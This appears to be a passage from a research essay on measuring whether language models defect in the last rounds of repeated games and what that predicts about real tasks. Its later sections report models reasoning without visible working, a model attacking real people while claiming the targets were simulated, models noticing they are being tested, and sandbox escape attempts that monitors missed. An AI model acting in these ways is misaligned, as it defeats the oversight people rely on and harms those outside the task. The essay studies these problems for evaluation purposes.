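Average cooperation rates for people and the model differed by 4 to 9 points, and both fell early and then levelled off. But in three of the four settings, people varied far more than copies of the model did. On the fixed grid, the number of cooperating neighbours also had opposite effects on what people and the model did after defecting. Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but the model still responded to its neighbours differently from people.

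When the last round pays more, it matters how cooperation is distributed among players, which an overall rate doesn't show. If 30 per cent of last-round moves are cooperative, three players in ten may always cooperate, or all ten may cooperate 30 per cent of the time. Three players in the first group can probably be trusted at higher stakes, but there may be none in the second.

A model that behaves like people at the start of a game won't necessarily do so at the end. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that eight of eleven open models made first-round contributions to a public good close to people's, but none matched what people contributed by the end.

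### A test that separates the causes

An experiment could tell most of these causes apart by varying the ending, the weights and the partner in the ten-round game:

- The ending is either known, with exactly ten rounds, or open, with at least ten rounds and a 90 per cent chance of another after round 10 and each later round.
- The weights are either equal or fivefold in round 10.
- The partner is a short program. It plays grim trigger without any explanation in the prompt, plays grim trigger with its rule in the prompt, or always cooperates with its rule in the prompt.

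In some games, the prompt has to explain the partner's rule because grim trigger and unconditional cooperation look identical until the model defects. Grim trigger works better than tit-for-tat in these games. In the open version, a player could gain 10 extra points by betraying a tit-for-tat partner in the fivefold round, lose 3 points by being exploited for one round, and then return to cooperation. Against grim trigger, the player would lose 2 points in each round after the betrayal, or 18 in total on average, so a selfish player should keep cooperating.

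These choices give twelve versions of the game. In a thirteenth, the ending is known, the partner's grim-trigger strategy is explained, and round 9 counts fivefold instead of round 10. Betraying in round 9 then earns a higher score than waiting until round 10, so a model that calculates should betray in round 9, while one that only follows a cue about last rounds should wait.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
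|---|---|
| Known or open ending, explained grim trigger, round 10 | Response to the ending. A selfish player who looks ahead defects only when the ending is known. |
| Equal or fivefold last round, unexplained partner, rounds 1 to 9 | Reputation building, which predicts more early cooperation when the last round is worth more. |
| Fivefold round 9 or fivefold round 10, explained grim trigger | A learned cue. A cue-follower defects in round 10 both times. |
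| Explained grim trigger or explained unconditional cooperator, rounds 1 to 9 | A preference for cooperating. A selfish player cooperates only with the grim-trigger partner. |
| Unexplained or explained grim trigger, known ending | Full backward induction. A player who reasons this way cooperates for nine rounds once it knows the partner's rule, but an unconditional defector doesn't. |

The second comparison won't work for a model that cooperates in all nine early rounds, because its cooperation rate can't rise. The experimenter would have to find payoffs at which the model sometimes defects in those rounds.

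A model that copies its partner without looking ahead would still look like a terminal cooperator. Telling the model that nothing follows round 10 might reveal the oversight, but the reminder could also act as a hint to defect. Asking how many rounds remain is a weaker check, because the model may answer correctly without using that information to choose a move.

Researchers should test *comprehension* in a separate conversation, so that the questions don't influence play. They should ask the model when the game can end, what each outcome pays in rounds 1 and 10 and, if the prompt explains it, how the partner responds to a defection. Bin Tareaf provides another check, a version of the game in which cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the partner does. A model that still defects in that version is misreading the payoffs or following a habit.

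Researchers should vary the prompt's wording as well. Swapping the order of the two moves lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that results changed significantly when the same payoffs came with different instructions and when past rounds were presented differently. Some versions should tell the model to maximise its points and others should give it no goal, so that researchers can detect obedience to the prompt.

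With 200 games per version, the margin of error is about 7 points for a rate near 50 per cent and about 10 points for a difference between two versions. All thirteen versions would take 2,600 games and about 37,000 moves per model. Repeating one prompt 200 times would add little, so the games should use many wordings, and the margin of error should reflect how much the results differ between wordings. The program must also record an empty reply as missing and allow enough tokens for an answer.

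Earlier studies used parts of this design. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared fixed and random endings in a prisoner's dilemma, and Bin Tareaf used fixed partners in an ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejecting an offer normally leaves both with nothing, but in one version the responder got 40 points for rejecting. Bin Tareaf presented responders with set offers between 10 and 50, because the models' own offers might never have fallen in the range that mattered. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training set its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs required, and the average rejection rate couldn't have identified that model.

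In the repeated game, an experimenter could similarly give every model the same record of nine cooperative rounds and ask only for the tenth move. That would make last-round choices easy to compare, but the models wouldn't have chosen the earlier moves.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model that mentions the game's ending when it explains why it cooperated or defected has noticed the ending, but has not necessarily drawn the right conclusion from it. In one version of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of the 148 explanations on which the coders agreed, and it almost always defected. GPT-4o Mini mentioned it in 3 of 10. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o Mini noted the 75 per cent chance but decided to cooperate anyway, because this could build trust for later rounds.

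A model's failure to mention something in its written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of how it chose its moves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

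The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Comparing 52 points with 42 is far easier than either, so a current model could plan a last-round betrayal without writing anything about it.

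Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when experimenters ask them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this unprompted. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can reason more without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

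A written reason can also be a poor justification for what a model does. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In a repeated game, a model that writes "my partner will probably defect" after nine cooperative rounds may likewise be making an excuse.

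Examining a model's internal activity avoids some of these problems. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could move Llama-3-8B's choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation by changing one component of that activity. But they tested one small, old model, and the component responded to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

A model's written reasons are still useful as predictions to test. If a model writes that it is defecting because nobody can punish it after round 10, it should cooperate in round 10 of a game that might continue after that round. If it still defects, the stated reason can't be the whole explanation.

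### Famous games and awareness of testing

A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat advice from its training texts. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the moves green and brown to make recognition less likely. Bin Tareaf gave the same game a new story, changed the numbers, and asked models outside the game whether they could name it. Unusual round weights also make such repetition less likely, because advice to defect in the last round is common but few texts are likely to discuss a game in which round 9 pays most.

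A separate problem is that models may recognise a test. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mentioned this possibility much more often in alignment tests than in ordinary use, while the rate in simulations of ordinary use was much closer to the real one. The study detected no such comments in capability tests, and a bare payoff table may look more like a capability test than an alignment test.

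A model that suspects a test could cooperate to appear safe or defect because the points harm nobody, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Counting how often a model explicitly mentions being tested won't reveal the direction, because test awareness is several partly related things, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes it. Researchers can sometimes detect the distinction between testing and real use in a model's internal activity even when its written reasoning barely mentions it.

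Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's harmful conduct as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This advice applies only partly to games. The rules of a prisoner's dilemma permit defection and no real person loses anything, so betrayal in the game is weaker evidence of bad conduct than an attack on someone outside a test.

### Do these games predict conduct in real tasks?

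The strongest argument that these games predict behavior elsewhere comes from tasks that closely resemble them. Suppose an agent buys from the same supplier every month, sees its profits as numbers and knows when the contract ends. If it has betrayed partners in the last rounds of games with many different wordings and payoffs, we have good reason to expect it to betray the supplier in the last month. Researchers can also repeat a final round hundreds of times, whereas a firm may see only a few contracts end. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links conduct in games to practical work, as its title indicates, though good teamwork is a different outcome from cooperating when betrayal would earn more.

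One argument against inferring strategic reasoning from a cooperation rate is that the rate changes easily. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended cooperation to both sides in nearly every story that Cobben and colleagues gave it, but in none of the bare payoff tables. Real tasks rarely come with a payoff table, so even a perfect measurement of play with one may not apply to them. Results also depend on the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, the share of best joint outcomes was 13 percentage points lower when two different models advised the two sides than when the same model advised both. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games, a single Llama-3-8B player was enough to end a larger model's cooperation.

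Defection is also harder to recognise outside a game, where no program labels each move. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor given only the model's actions missed 45 per cent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. Some failures of cooperation have no equivalent in these games. The agents that shared a budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments performed poorly, largely because many of them took no action.

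The games are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it will do it. If a model moves its betrayal to round 9 when that round pays most, it can time a betrayal for profit, and a firm should allow for that when it sets contract terms. A high cooperation rate under one prompt is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, because a different partner, a larger final payment or a few changed words could lower it.
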